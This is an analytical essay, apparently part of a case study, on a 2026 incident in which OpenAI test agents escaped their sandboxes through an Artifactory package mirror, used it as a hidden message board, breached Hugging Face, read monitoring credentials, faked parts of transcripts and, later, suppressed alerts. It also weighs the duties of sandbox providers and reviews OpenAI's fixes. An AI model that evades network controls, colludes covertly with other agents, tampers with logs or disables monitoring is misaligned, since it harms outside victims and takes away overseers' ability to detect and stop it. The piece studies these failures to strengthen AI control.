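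One argument for leaving the duty with the customer is that the customer wrote the application, opened it to the internet and could have restricted it. Modal rents out general-purpose computers and can't easily tell a security researcher's experiment from an attack. To find out, it might have to inspect customers' code and traffic, which many customers would reasonably refuse. Blocking outgoing traffic by default would also break ordinary jobs that download packages or call a model API. E2B, another sandbox company, also allows outgoing traffic by default (*Internet access*), so Modal's setting was not unusual.

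A duty broad enough to make Modal responsible for every harmful thing its customers' containers send would also make Hugging Face responsible for every harmful thing people host with it. In May, agents used exposed tokens to build a web relay on Hugging Face's hosting service, and in July they passed commands to its hijacked servers through one of its public datasets. OpenAI has no evidence that the May relay was connected to the July break-in.

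On the other side, outsiders bear the damage from an open sandbox while the provider and its customer get the convenience, so neither has enough reason to choose safer settings unless someone makes them. The provider can also fix the problem for thousands of customers at once. A competitor, Daytona, already has safer defaults, which suggests they are practical. Daytona's *Network Limits (Firewall)* describes automatic limits on outgoing traffic that depend on the customer's tier.

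The second argument seems stronger for sandboxes that run code from strangers and can contact any address, because these are useful to attackers whatever their owners intended. Without reading anyone's code, Modal could require customers to list the addresses a sandbox may contact before they open it to the public without a login. This rule might not have protected Hugging Face, however, because people who run AI code often download models and datasets from there and would probably include it on the list.

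Providers also owe outsiders a quick response when something goes wrong. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs recovered from their base on Modal. If the container had disappeared first, as sandboxes are supposed to, much of that evidence could have been lost. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, similarly points to the need for lasting logs and a coordinated response between Hugging Face and Modal. A provider could meet this duty by keeping basic connection records for a few weeks and answering urgent reports from people who aren't customers.

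OpenAI's duty to outsiders is easier to establish, because it started the test and supplied the models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Bonta calls its practices a public nuisance, a legal claim about harm to the public that doesn't depend on a contract. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and would not give the state details, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

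### Were OpenAI's controls independent?

OpenAI's main security lesson is that companies need several independent controls. It had several controls in July: containers held the agents, network rules blocked direct connections, and monitoring tools looked for suspicious activity. On 9 July the network rules stopped an agent that tried to reach the internet directly, but the agent then went out through Artifactory.

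Artifactory was the approved way to get packages, but it also gave the agents an unapproved way onto the internet and a place where supposedly separate agents could exchange messages. This was a common-cause failure because the agents got around both the network rules and their isolation from each other by exploiting one service.

The agents also came close to defeating the monitoring. On 19 July, less than three hours after the alert, they read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for sensors belonging to the monitoring tool that had detected them. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials, but they had time to try, because responders did not begin stopping the tests until five and a half hours after the alert.

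The repair in early July had the same weakness. OpenAI removed the shared credential, blocked the known route and put a new copy of Artifactory in the same position. Wiping the message board did not remove what the research model had learned, because OpenAI had trained it while the board existed. Within two days of the tests resuming, agents built another board using folder names instead of file names.

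Suppose each of 1,200 isolated agents had a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If the agents stayed isolated, an agent that found a way out would still have had to plan the rest of the attack alone. With a message board, it could tell the other 1,199, and each of them could work on a different part.

OpenAI's lesson is therefore right, but to apply it, a company has to work out what an attacker could reach by taking over each service or credential that its controls share.

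### What OpenAI changed

| Weakness in July | What OpenAI changed | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Artifactory offered a way around the network rules | Removed it from the research sandboxes and set separate limits at the sandbox and at the wider cluster | One administrator's credential might control both limits |
| On-call staff let a suspicious test continue | Told staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Staff might not respond; automatic shutdown was still in development in August |
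| Nobody monitored the agents' reasoning in these tests | Required such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests | A model might hide its intentions or mislead the monitor |
| Agents could reach the monitoring tool's credentials | Added more sensors, tripwires and automatic checks that controls are working | Agents might learn to disable these too |

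Removing Artifactory is the most convincing change because it closes the route regardless of how the models behave. The separate network limits should also help, provided OpenAI manages them separately.

OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident. METR and Redwood Research also found that agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its monitors read.

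The June alert is a reason to value the 30-minute rule at least as much as the monitor. OpenAI detected the agents in June and traced them to the right test, but its staff decided to let the test continue. Better detection would not have changed that decision unless it also gave them a stronger reason to stop.

OpenAI could also keep some safeguards on during these tests. When it reran ExploitGym with the instructions and harness from its public products, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. A model told to touch nothing but its assigned target can still try to hack that target. But Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents in July. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agents ignored a clear limit or never received one.

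METR and Redwood Research did not assess the changes either. OpenAI set the scope of their review, which covered the agents' behaviour up to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings, but it was working for OpenAI. The monitoring problem remained in October, when, according to California's complaint, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.
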